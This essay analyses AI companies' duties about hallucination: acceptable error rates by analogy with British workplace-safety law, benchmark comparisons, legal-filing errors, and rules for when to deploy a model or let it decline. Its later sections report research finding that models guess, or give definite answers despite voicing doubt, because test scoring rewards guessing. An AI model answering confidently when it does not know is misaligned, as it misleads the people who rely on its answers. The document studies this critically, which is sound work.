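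Roderick Chisholm drew attention in 1963 to what he called contrary-to-duty imperatives, which are duties that apply when someone fails to do what they ought to do. In his example, a man ought to go and help his neighbours, and if he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. But if he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. Vranas (2018) observes in *I Ought, Therefore I Can Obey* that the typical version of "ought implies can" does not settle questions about such conditional duties.

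A duty of disclosure fits Chisholm's pattern. The company ought not to state falsehoods, but if it offers an assistant that sometimes states them, it ought not to let users believe that the answers are always true. It can meet this second duty by testing the assistant and publishing the results. A user who knows that the assistant often gets load limits wrong has reason to check the figure.

The case for abstention is more direct, since declining to answer fulfils the duty not to state what is false. It is strongest when there is some sign that the model is guessing and the user would lose little by looking elsewhere. It is weaker when the user has nowhere else to look, because the duty to help could then outweigh the duty not to state what is false. The company would have to compare the harm of a false answer with the harm of no answer.

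The duty to confine an assistant's use follows from the duty not to harm others. A company that can't ensure its assistant gives every load limit correctly can still refuse to sell it for setting load limits, or require an engineer to check the figures. People may use a general assistant for work the company has told them to avoid. Since "ought implies can," the company does not have to prevent every misuse, but it should do what it can about the ones it could expect.

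A duty to keep reducing errors depends on whether improvement is possible. Vranas discusses people who cannot feel grateful at will. They can still act gratefully and try to become more grateful over time, and they are excused from trying only if some permanent condition makes gratitude impossible for them. Many language model errors, such as DeepSeek's letter-counting mistakes, can also be reduced gradually. A model cannot gradually improve on birthdays that are missing from its training data, so the company has to provide another source or let the model decline to answer.

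A company can also do more about an error once it learns of it. It may have had no way of knowing that its assistant would give the wrong capacity for a particular lift. After a user reports the mistake with a photograph of the manufacturer's plate, the company can correct the figure or block the answer. It can no longer plead inability if the assistant gives the next person the same wrong figure.

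## The view that errors must be accepted, and how an acceptable rate is set

Someone can accept that a company has all these duties and still think it should release an assistant that sometimes states falsehoods. On this view the company needs no excuse, because what people gain from the true answers makes some false ones acceptable.

### The case for acceptance

Every source of information is sometimes wrong. Encyclopedias print wrong dates, colleagues misremember, and people draw false conclusions from their own experience, which is why Bowen Xu thinks language models cannot avoid errors either. We still consult fallible sources because we would be worse off without them. We accept physical risks for a similar reason. According to *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the British Health and Safety Executive's guide to how it makes decisions, electricity kills roughly one person in a million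 each year but saves many more lives by powering heating, lighting and life support machines. Xu and colleagues apply this reasoning to language models, calling occasional inaccuracies "acceptable compromises" where people need to process a great deal of information quickly. They add that people must verify the output where precision is critical.

The argument has a well-known counterpart in economics. Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, criticised what he called the "nirvana approach", which judges an existing arrangement against an unattainable ideal. He directed the criticism at Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that private firms would invest too little in invention and concluded that the government or a similar body should pay for it. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) likens the approach to a skating judge who sees faults in the first of two performances and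 gives the prize to the second without watching it. Demsetz also observed that nobody calls mining companies inefficient for leaving some iron ore in the ground because it would cost too much to dig up.

A person who rejects an assistant just because it is sometimes wrong makes the judge's mistake. They should ask what people would use instead, which might be a search engine, a busy colleague or a guess. If those alternatives are wrong more often, or leave people with no answer, rejecting the assistant does not help them.

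Banerjee and colleagues, who hold that no improvement can eliminate hallucination, end their paper by recommending language models, provided users know the risks, rely on common sense and their own knowledge to avoid believing false output, and treat the models as "extensions, and not replacements, of human thought". Steve Phillips is blunter in his TechRadar column *Think AI hallucinations are bad?*, where he writes, "Demanding perfection and accuracy from a system is a human flaw." Phillips is a software executive who co-founded a market research software company and is writing for other businesses, so he is not a neutral judge of how much error customers should accept. But he also tells companies to review model output and double-check its sources.

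### From "not zero" to "acceptable"

Phillips's sentence treats perfection and accuracy as a single demand, but people can want accuracy without expecting perfection. Although maintenance cannot guarantee that a lift will never break down, nobody would conclude that a breakdown one day in ten is acceptable.

If an error rate of zero is out of reach, any permissible rate must be above zero. This does not establish whether 1%, 10% or 40% is permissible, or that today's models have reached the lowest achievable rate. Suzuki and colleagues likewise warn against drawing practical conclusions too quickly from the impossibility theorems.

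Demsetz's argument calls for a comparison, so it doesn't fill the gap. A company that points out that perfection is impossible, and then keeps its current model without considering a better one, has also judged one option without examining the other. Demsetz also described the "people could be different" fallacy, which is to favour an arrangement that would work only if people behaved in ways they don't. A company commits this fallacy if it calls its error rate acceptable because users will check every answer, when most of them won't. The conditions that Banerjee and colleagues set may also depend on unrealistic behaviour.

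### How measured error rates have changed

Judging whether today's error rate is the lowest achievable depends partly on how it is measured. A fair comparison between older and newer models needs the same questions, instructions and denominator. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that comes close to this, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without search or other tools and are told to decline unless they are confident. The main score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong.

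The researchers work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models and has continued to publish results for new ones. Subtracting a model's score from its percentage of right answers gives the share of all questions it answered falsely. The table's last column gives what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, which is false answers as a share of the questions the model did not get right. Most of the figures in the last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from rounded results.

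| Model | Right, share of all questions | Wrong, share of all questions | Wrong, share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% |

The two Gemini models, whose results come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, make the clearest comparison. The newer one gave about as many right answers as its predecessor and little more than half as many wrong ones, so the 40% rate was not inevitable for a model with that much knowledge.

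The other two companies' models improved by one measure and got worse by another. GPT-5.5, which Artificial Analysis gives a score of 20, answered 37% of all questions falsely, down from 49% for GPT-5, but its hallucination rate was 86%, up from 81%. It answered more questions correctly, which left fewer to get wrong, but it guessed on a larger share of those. Artificial Analysis's results show the same pattern from Claude 4.1 Opus to Claude Fable 5.1. The share of all questions answered falsely is the better guide to how many falsehoods users will receive, while the hallucination rate shows how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

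Jackson and colleagues filtered the questions to be difficult for leading models, so an assistant that can search the web should do far better on everyday questions. Some of the questions are public, so developers could have trained their models on the answers. A revised version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, shows little sign of this, since 86 models scored almost the same on its public and private questions.

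The revised version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its results do not belong in the table. Its lowest hallucination rate is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, so at most about 4% of Argon's responses were false. But Argon's overall score was outside the top three, which is possible at that hallucination rate only if it got fewer than half of the questions right. It avoided false answers partly by leaving many questions unanswered.

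Kalai and colleagues state that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models, citing the system cards (developers' reports on their own models) for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Progress in factual recall has been less steady. Storchan reports in *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations* that GPT-5 scored 51% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions, while GPT-5.2 scored 39% and GPT-5.4 scored 45%. He thinks memorising facts has become less important for models that can look them up. A model may also score lower only because it declined to answer more often.

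A developer can also reduce errors in an existing model. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple check on SimpleQA in which the model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. The figures below are shares of all questions, and those for wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check | Right, without check | Right, with check |
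|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% | 71% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | 49% | 42% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | 49% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 37% | 34% |

None of the four models had reached its lowest possible rate of false answers. The check removed between a third and two thirds of their false answers without new training, but it also removed some correct answers and required running the model three times per question instead of once. Whether a developer should use the check despite these drawbacks depends on what rate of false answers counts as acceptable.

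### How other fields decide what is acceptable

British workplace safety law has long dealt with risks that nobody can eliminate. It generally requires employers to reduce them as far as is "reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that this does not require every physically possible precaution. The employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit a precaution only by showing that these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

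HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable") explains that an employer may have to take a precaution even if it costs more than the benefit is worth. It would be grossly disproportionate to spend £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. HSE accepts that some accidents will still happen, since the only way to remove a risk entirely is to stop the activity.

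Under this standard, a company that used GPT-5 without the consistency check would have to justify leaving it out. For every 100 questions like those on SimpleQA, the check prevents about 30 false answers and loses about seven right ones, and it roughly triples the computing required. That hardly seems disproportionate for questions about load limits. The company might have a better case for omitting the check for casual questions about acronyms.

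The main objection is that the standard relies heavily on judgment, and the company that would bear the cost of a precaution usually knows most about that cost. HSE admits that weighing risk against sacrifice can be like comparing apples and pears. It usually avoids this difficulty by asking whether an employer follows recognised good practice, but a new technology may not have any. A precaution also does not become compulsory just because a few careful firms have adopted it. If every way of reducing a risk is expensive enough, the weighing alone could allow the risk to continue, however large.

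HSE therefore combines the weighing with limits. For risks of death, its guide suggests these boundaries:

| Annual risk of death to an individual | HSE's view |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose the risk | Unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in unusual circumstances |
| Between that limit and 1 in a million | Tolerable in return for benefits, if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
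| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

HSE also expects periodic reviews of tolerable risks to take account of new knowledge and new precautions. Under a similar rule for AI companies, an error rate that was tolerable for GPT-5 might not be tolerable for its successors, because an inexpensive way to reduce errors may have appeared since.

These figures can't be converted directly into error rates for a language model. They cover only deaths, and HSE describes them as guidelines to interpret with common sense. The limit of 1 in 1,000 comes from HSE's work on nuclear power stations, and HSE wrote in an earlier document that other industries need not have precisely the same limits. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues also criticise how industry uses such figures.

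An assistant's average error rate can also hide serious problems, as the average risk from gas did in Britain. In the late 1990s, gas killed about one member of the British public in 1.5 million each year, which is below HSE's lowest boundary. HSE still took action, because some landlords were saving money by skipping safety checks and putting their tenants at greater risk. People also disagree about where to set a limit. RoSPA, a British accident prevention charity, observes that those who create a risk may consider their own precautions adequate when those exposed to it do not, especially if those exposed gain nothing from the activity.

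Demsetz's approach suggests comparing the assistant with the best available alternative. This comparison usefully tests whether people are better off, but the result depends on the person and the question. Someone who wants to know a lift's capacity can read the manufacturer's plate, which is almost certainly more reliable than an assistant with a 1% error rate. Someone with an obscure tax question and no money for an accountant may otherwise have to guess. The assistant could therefore be better than the alternatives on average and still leave people worse informed about some things, such as lift capacities.

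Comparing an assistant with the alternatives can also set too low a standard. If the only alternative is guessing, an assistant that does slightly better will pass, even if its developer could easily halve its errors. The developer should therefore also compare the assistant with an improved version of itself, which again raises the question of how much improvement is reasonable to expect.

### Scale, severity and detection

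An error rate that seems small to one user can produce many false answers across all users. Storchan estimates that about 1.8 billion people used AI in one year. Suppose that 1.2 billion people each ask an assistant one factual question a week, and that 1% of the answers are false. That makes 12 million false answers a week, or more than 600 million a year. If errors are independent, each user has about a 41% chance of receiving at least one false answer in a year.

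HSE recognises that a risk can be low for each individual and still be unacceptable in total. But 12 million false answers a week do not by themselves make this assistant unacceptable, since it also gives nearly 1.2 billion true ones. To judge whether it is acceptable, we need to know what the false answers are about and how many people believe them.

Some errors are much worse than others, even on the same subject. If the assistant understates a lift's capacity, people may make an unnecessary second trip, but if it overstates the capacity, they may overload the lift. Suppose that one false answer in 1,000 could injure someone who believed it. The assistant would then give 12,000 such answers a week, and the number that did any harm would depend on how many users noticed the mistake.

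| Wrong, share of all answers | Dangerous false answers a week | Share that users catch | Dangerous false answers a week that nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12,000 | 90% | 1,200 |
| 1% | 12,000 | 50% | 6,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,200 | 90% | 120 |
| 0.1% | 1,200 | None | 1,200 |

If the assistant made a tenth as many dangerous errors, but users who had been catching 90% of them stopped checking altogether, just as many would go uncaught. Users probably wouldn't stop altogether, but they have less reason to check a source that is rarely wrong. To know whether its error rate is acceptable, a company therefore has to study both how many answers are false and what its users do with them.

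Catching an error also requires knowledge or another source. When Phillips asked a model to assess his company's customer reviews, its answer attributed poor results to "electricity structure systems". The model had confused the company with a maker of electric car chargers that has the same name. Phillips saw at once that something was wrong because he knows what his company sells. A prospective customer might have had more trouble spotting a less absurd mistake.

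Storchan argues that human checking cannot keep up as models take on longer tasks, because each factual claim ideally needs a separate check. A building manager can verify one load limit by reading the plate. But a model that gets 1% of its claims wrong will make two false claims on average in a safety report of 200, and the manager may have to check all 200 to find them.

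## The view that fallible models should be confined to suitable uses

If a building manager has to check all 200 claims in a safety report, the company behind the assistant could decide not to offer it for safety reports. Xu and colleagues give similar advice in the discussion after their proofs, where they write that, without external aids, language models "cannot be used automatically in any safety-critical decision-making". The aids they mean are databases, human control, guardrails (rules that keep output within ethical and legal limits) and "fences" (a list of critical tasks that should never be handed over entirely to a model). They also want regulation to keep models out of work that is beyond the models' abilities.

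Xu and colleagues call this view a direct corollary of their theorems. That claims too much, because the theorems don't establish an error rate for any particular job. Machines already make safety-critical decisions without human help. A lift's controller stops an overloaded car from moving, and people accept this because engineers have tested the controller, not because anyone has proved that it could learn every computable function.

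They also favor human control because decisions about human life call for empathy and ethical judgment. This reason would apply even to a model that never made a factual error. It is a stronger reason for restricting the use of models in sentencing criminals than in setting load limits, where the only aim is to get a number right.

Xu and colleagues also admit that it is hard to know which uses are suitable, because a task that is easy for people can be hard for a model, and vice versa. Few people would have guessed that a chatbot able to explain tax law might miscount the letters in a word.

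### The strict view

The strict view is that a company has a duty to withhold a model from any use where its errors would be grave and hard to catch. The view's main attraction is that companies can't use "ought implies can" as an excuse, since any company can decline to release a product. Even a company that can't take its model back, because it published the model for anyone to download, could have kept it private.

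But being able to do something does not imply a duty to do it. The fact that a hospital can stop performing surgery, for example, does not mean that it should. The strict view also needs the premise that the model's errors in a given use do more harm than the model does good, which will be true of only some uses.

This argument does not seem to apply to two kinds of use. A use is tolerable if a false output does little harm even when nobody notices it, and checkable if someone can catch a false output before it does harm, without too much effort or expense. Inventing names for a café is tolerable, and reading a lift's capacity from a photograph of its plate is checkable for anyone standing beside the plate. Withholding the model is worth considering for any use that is neither.

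### A rule for deciding

A simple rule makes this more precise. A company should deploy a model for a use only if

B > C + e × m × H.

Here B is the average benefit of an answer compared with what the user would otherwise have done, C is the cost of checking it, e is the share of answers that are false, m is the share of false answers that the check misses, and H is the average harm of a false answer that the check misses.

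The figures below are invented. They are for one model that gives false answers 5% of the time in every use, although a real model's error rate would vary with the task.

| Use | B | C | m | H | C + e × m × H | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming topics for a talk, unchecked | £1 | £0 | 100% | £0.40 | £0.02 | Yes |
| Writing code, with tests | £20 | £2 | 10% | £500 | £4.50 | Yes |
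| Writing code, without tests | £20 | £0 | 100% | £500 | £25 | No |
| Drug doses, checked by a nurse | £5 | £4 | 2% | £10,000 | £14 | No |

The model is equally fallible in all four rows. Brainstorming is a suitable use because errors hardly matter there, and coding is suitable only because the tests catch most of the errors in the code.

Supplying drug doses is not a suitable use for a fallible model, even though a nurse checking its answers misses only one error in 50. A second nurse, checking independently, might reduce the misses to one in 2,500, but two checks would cost £8, more than the answer is worth. The answer is worth little because a nurse who has to look up the dose in a reference book to check the model could have used the book in the first place.

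The rule is more permissive than the strict view because a large enough benefit can justify a grave risk. It also adds up gains and losses regardless of who they affect. A hospital might save the nurse's time while the patient bears the risk of a wrong dose, and a supporter of the strict view could reasonably object to weighing the hospital's saving against the patient's injury.

### How well people catch false answers

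The case for checkable uses depends on m, and the best-documented evidence comes from law. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three legal research tools that search a library of documents before answering: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They put 202 questions to the tools between March and May 2024. They graded the answers by hand, counting an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it.

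Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of all questions, and the Westlaw tool on 33%. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a legal library. Ask Practical Law AI also gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions, so nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination.

Many of these errors would survive a quick check. The Westlaw tool reported the opposite of what the Supreme Court had held in one decision. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as in force, citing the case in which the state's supreme court had struck it down. Both cases exist, so a lawyer would have had to read them to find the mistake. Magesh and colleagues conclude that lawyers must either verify every claim, which uses up much of the time the tool was meant to save, or take a risk they cannot measure. In terms of the rule, lawyers can lower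 m only by raising C.

The percentages are not a fair estimate of what lawyers see today. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions to test vendors' claims to have eliminated hallucination, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that the products they tested now appear out of date. But LLRX also reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw product.

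The closest thing to a retest is Vals AI's *VLAIR*, which covered different products. In July 2025, it tested ChatGPT, three specialist tools and a group of lawyers working without generative AI on 200 legal research questions. The AI products scored 78–81% for accuracy where they gave a response, and all four beat the lawyers on accuracy and on the quality of their sources. The lawyers lost some marks for shorter answers. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were missing. The result is still a problem for the strict view, because it suggests that the person checking a model's answers is fallible too.

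When people don't check a model's output, its errors can end up in court filings. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions in cases where generative AI produced fake citations or other false content. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

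The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin credits better models and tools for the decline, and he told Robert that there were not that many cases, all things considered. The true number is surely higher. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many false citations go unnoticed, that judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find.

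In each of these cases, whoever filed the document had missed the error or had not looked for it. We can't estimate m from the database, because nobody knows how many false citations lawyers caught before filing. But the cases do show that a known risk of punishment doesn't always make people check. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose clerk had found invented quotations in a draft written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

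Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for excessive trust in a machine's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

Professionals may do better than this. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent where experts did work that resembled their real jobs. This is encouraging for nurses and lawyers, but a count of studies does not establish whether a nurse misses 2% or 20% of wrong doses. With the figures above, that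 difference is worth £90 an answer.

The design of the check also matters. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking an answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. Asking people to decide for themselves before seeing the machine's answer also helped. But if a nurse has to work out a dose before seeing the model's answer, the model doesn't save her that work.

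### Output that a machine can check

Some output needs almost no human checking. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that tests every step of a formal mathematical proof against fixed rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. A model can propose a thousand bad proofs without doing harm, because m is close to zero and each check takes very little effort. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Tests for computer code offer weaker protection, since they detect only the faults their author thought to look for.

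Software can partly check legal citations. Free Law Project, the American non-profit for which Hicks writes, offers a tool that compares citations with more than 18 million on record and flags those it cannot find. Hicks explains that this catches invented cases, but only a careful reader will notice when a real case does not support the point it is cited for. Detecting a weak argument requires a lawyer who knows the client.

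Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 documented errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 20% were false quotations and 26% were misdescriptions of real cases. An automatic citation lookup could therefore have flagged about half of the errors, and a text search of the opinions could have found many of the false quotations. The true share of errors that require careful reading to detect is probably larger than 26%, because courts are less likely to notice misdescriptions.

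Nothing similar exists for the lift. A program cannot deduce from general rules how many people a particular lift can carry, so it needs the manufacturer's figure. A company that has this figure can show it to users directly.

### How companies try to confine their models

One way to confine a model to suitable uses is to state what it is for. Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, and the label, instructions and advertising are evidence of that intention. A company that makes no medical claims for a chatbot can therefore stay outside the regulation even if many people ask it about their symptoms.

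Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and Practical Law, objected to an early version of the Stanford study because the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI to research primary law, "which is not its intended use". The company named Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research as the right tool, according to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). The researchers then tested that tool as well, and it hallucinated about twice as often. The objection was partly fair, because Ask Practical Law AI draws only on articles by the company's own lawyers, but the product had still answered many of the questions.

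Customers agree to usage policies that forbid certain uses. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 prohibit tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. This makes users responsible for confining the model to suitable uses, and the company usually cannot see whether a professional is involved.

A company can also build a product for a single field. This is the most convincing method in principle, but a field may be too broad. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), 66.9% of the models' references to precedents were hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of their references to statutes. A product restricted to legal work would produce both kinds of reference. Magesh and colleagues observe that existing legal tools accept any legal question, and that a tool for one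 well-defined task would be far easier to test.

Courts can require people to check a model's output. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court changed its rules so that filers must verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. The rule lets filers use any model but makes them responsible for the result.

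### Two objections to confinement

People use general-purpose models outside their stated uses. The Straits Times reports that Charlotin's data indicates the people who filed false citations had mostly used mainstream chatbots, particularly ChatGPT. A developer can enforce limits by making the model decline certain questions, but the wording of a question often doesn't reveal how the answer will be used. A nurse about to give an injection and a student revising for an exam might ask the same question about a drug dose.

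If no label or filter works, the company has to judge all uses together. Suppose nearly all questions are like the brainstorming example, each worth £0.98 after subtracting expected harm, and a few come from people who will take a drug dose without checking it. With the same figures as before, each of these dose questions loses £495 on average. The model does more good than harm if one question in 1,000 is a dose question, but slightly more harm than good if two are. A supporter of the strict view would then have grounds for withholding the whole product, though reducing the number of dose questions it answers would preserve far more of the benefit.

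The other objection is that withholding a model harms people who have no better source. Hicks notes that people often turn to AI for legal help because they cannot get a lawyer. Ochsner reports in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* that Charlotin, who has probably seen more false citations than anyone, still thinks AI improves access to justice.

These users gain the most from a good answer but are the least able to recognise a bad one. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) suggests that they may also receive more false answers, because they describe their problems in everyday language and may start from a misconception that the model does not correct. The paper presents this as plausible but unproven, and there is some evidence against it. The tools that Magesh and colleagues tested were most accurate on questions with a false premise, although lawyers wrote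 those questions.

For people without a lawyer, both B and m are high, so the rule gives no general answer, but it does favour considering each task separately. They can safely ask a chatbot to explain what a court form is for, because they can catch most mistakes by checking the court's own guidance. Letting the chatbot choose the precedents is riskier, unless they can look them up and understand them.

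### What evidence would settle a disputed use

Rearranged, the rule would require a company to show that the share of answers that are both false and uncaught, e × m, is below (B − C)/H. That limit is 3.6% for code with tests and 0.01%, or one answer in 10,000, for drug doses.

To establish this, the company would have to test real users as well as the model. It would have to give them questions from their work, under normal time pressure, and record how long they spent checking and which false answers they accepted. It could plant some known errors, but not so many that users became unusually alert. It would also need to know which questions people ask, and Magesh and colleagues point out that only the providers have that information.

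The trial must be large enough for the stakes. If a trial of n answers produces no uncaught errors, we can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. A trial of 202 answers, the number of questions in the Stanford study, could show that the rate is below about 1.5%. That would be enough for the code, but the doses would require a trial of 30,000 answers with no uncaught errors.

Supporters of the strict view would keep the model out of dosing until the company had this evidence, but the delay need not be permanent. Nurses could review the model's doses as if they were going to use them, while patients received doses the hospital had worked out in the usual way. The hospital could then count the errors its nurses missed without exposing patients to them.

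## How often a model should decline to answer

The hospital could use a model that declines the dose questions it is most likely to get wrong, instead of one that answers every question or no model at all. The nurses would then have fewer false answers to catch, but they would also lose some correct ones. How often the model should decline depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

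### A rule for answering

Suppose that a correct answer is worth 1 point, declining is worth 0, and an error costs L points. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, then giving it is worth, on average,

p − (1 − p)·L.

The model should answer only if this is greater than 0, the value of declining. Collecting the terms in p gives p·(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only if

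p > t, where t = L/(1 + L).

Kalai and colleagues call t the correctness threshold. They trace the practice of penalising errors to a 1970 paper on machine recognition, in which C. K. Chow examined how a system should balance errors against refusals to classify.

If an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, L is 1 and the threshold is 50%. An L of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and an L of 9 raises it to 90%. Suppose a correct load limit saves a building manager five minutes and a wrong one wastes an hour of her time. Then L is 12, and the model should answer only if it is more than 92% likely to be right. If she would notice nine in ten wrong limits before they did any harm, L falls to 1.2 and the threshold to about 55%.

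The rule assumes that declining does the user no harm. If declining loses D points, the threshold becomes (L − D)/(1 + L). For a parent calling a poison-control line, no answer may be almost as bad as a wrong one, which would put D close to L and the threshold close to zero.

### Why most tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models count only correct answers, which amounts to setting L to 0. The threshold is then also 0, so a model should always guess. If a model picks random dates for the birthdays of 36,500 strangers, it will get about 100 right and 36,400 wrong, and still score higher than a model that declines every question.

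Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is never the best choice on a test that marks answers right or wrong and gives no credit for declining. Each question has a finite list of possible answers, and the grader would accept at least one of them. Whatever the model believes, the probabilities it gives to each answer being right must therefore add up to at least 1. At least one answer then has some chance of earning the point, while declining has none.

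They also reviewed ten influential tests from four leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, grades conversations on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a response that does not help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 for a fair response with problems such as hallucinations. An honest refusal could therefore score lower than a partly false answer.

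These scores matter if developers train models to improve them, and some evidence suggests that such training discourages abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. In a typical example, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog but does not state the dog's weight, on which the dose depends. The researchers also compared versions of one model saved at successive stages of post-training. The first two stages mostly improved its ability to abstain, but the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct, reduced that ability.

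Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models correctly abstained 24% less often on average. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues hypothesize that the rewards used in training are responsible. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models have an internal indication that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain.

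### An experiment with four models

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. For instance, a question might include the rule that a correct answer earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. Under a closed rubric, the question does not include the scoring rule.

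A February 2026 study used SimpleQA to test whether open rubrics would give developers a reason to adopt the consistency check, in which a model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. Disagreement is a useful sign of guessing. In an earlier test, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, requesting a date only if the model knew it. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, because his birthday is in autumn.

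The table gives each model's average score per question, first without the check and then with it.

| Model | Closed rubric, L = 0 | Closed rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
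| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy, so a developer who wanted the highest accuracy would leave the check out. When the scoring deducts a point for each error, the check raises every score.

Declining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so for that case under an open rubric, the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. The check's small gains in that column come from better guesses and are not evidence about abstention.

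Stating the penalty improved the scores even without the check. At L = 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, so these models could already decline more sensibly than they did by default. They still answered too often when the penalty was higher. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than they would have scored by declining every question. A negative score at L = 3 means that more than a quarter of the model's answers were wrong, although the stated scoring made an answer worthwhile only if it was more than 75% likely to be right.

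The closed-rubric results also show how serious an error must be for the check to be worth using. The next table lists how many right and wrong answers the check removed per 100 questions, and the penalty for a wrong answer at which the two balance.

| Model | Right answers lost | Wrong answers removed | Break-even penalty L | Equivalent threshold t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 | 30 | 0.23 | 19% |
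| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 10 | 0.30 | 23% |
| Grok 4 | 13 | 32 | 0.41 | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 19 | 0.53 | 34% |

Only seven (19%) of the 37 answers that GPT-5 lost were right. The check is therefore worthwhile if an error is more than about a quarter as bad as a correct answer is good. For Gemini 3 Pro, the threshold is about half. These figures are approximate because the published scores are rounded, and the break-even penalty for Claude Opus 4.5 could be from about 0.2 to 0.4. For all four models, the check is worthwhile even for someone who considers an error much less bad than a correct answer is good.

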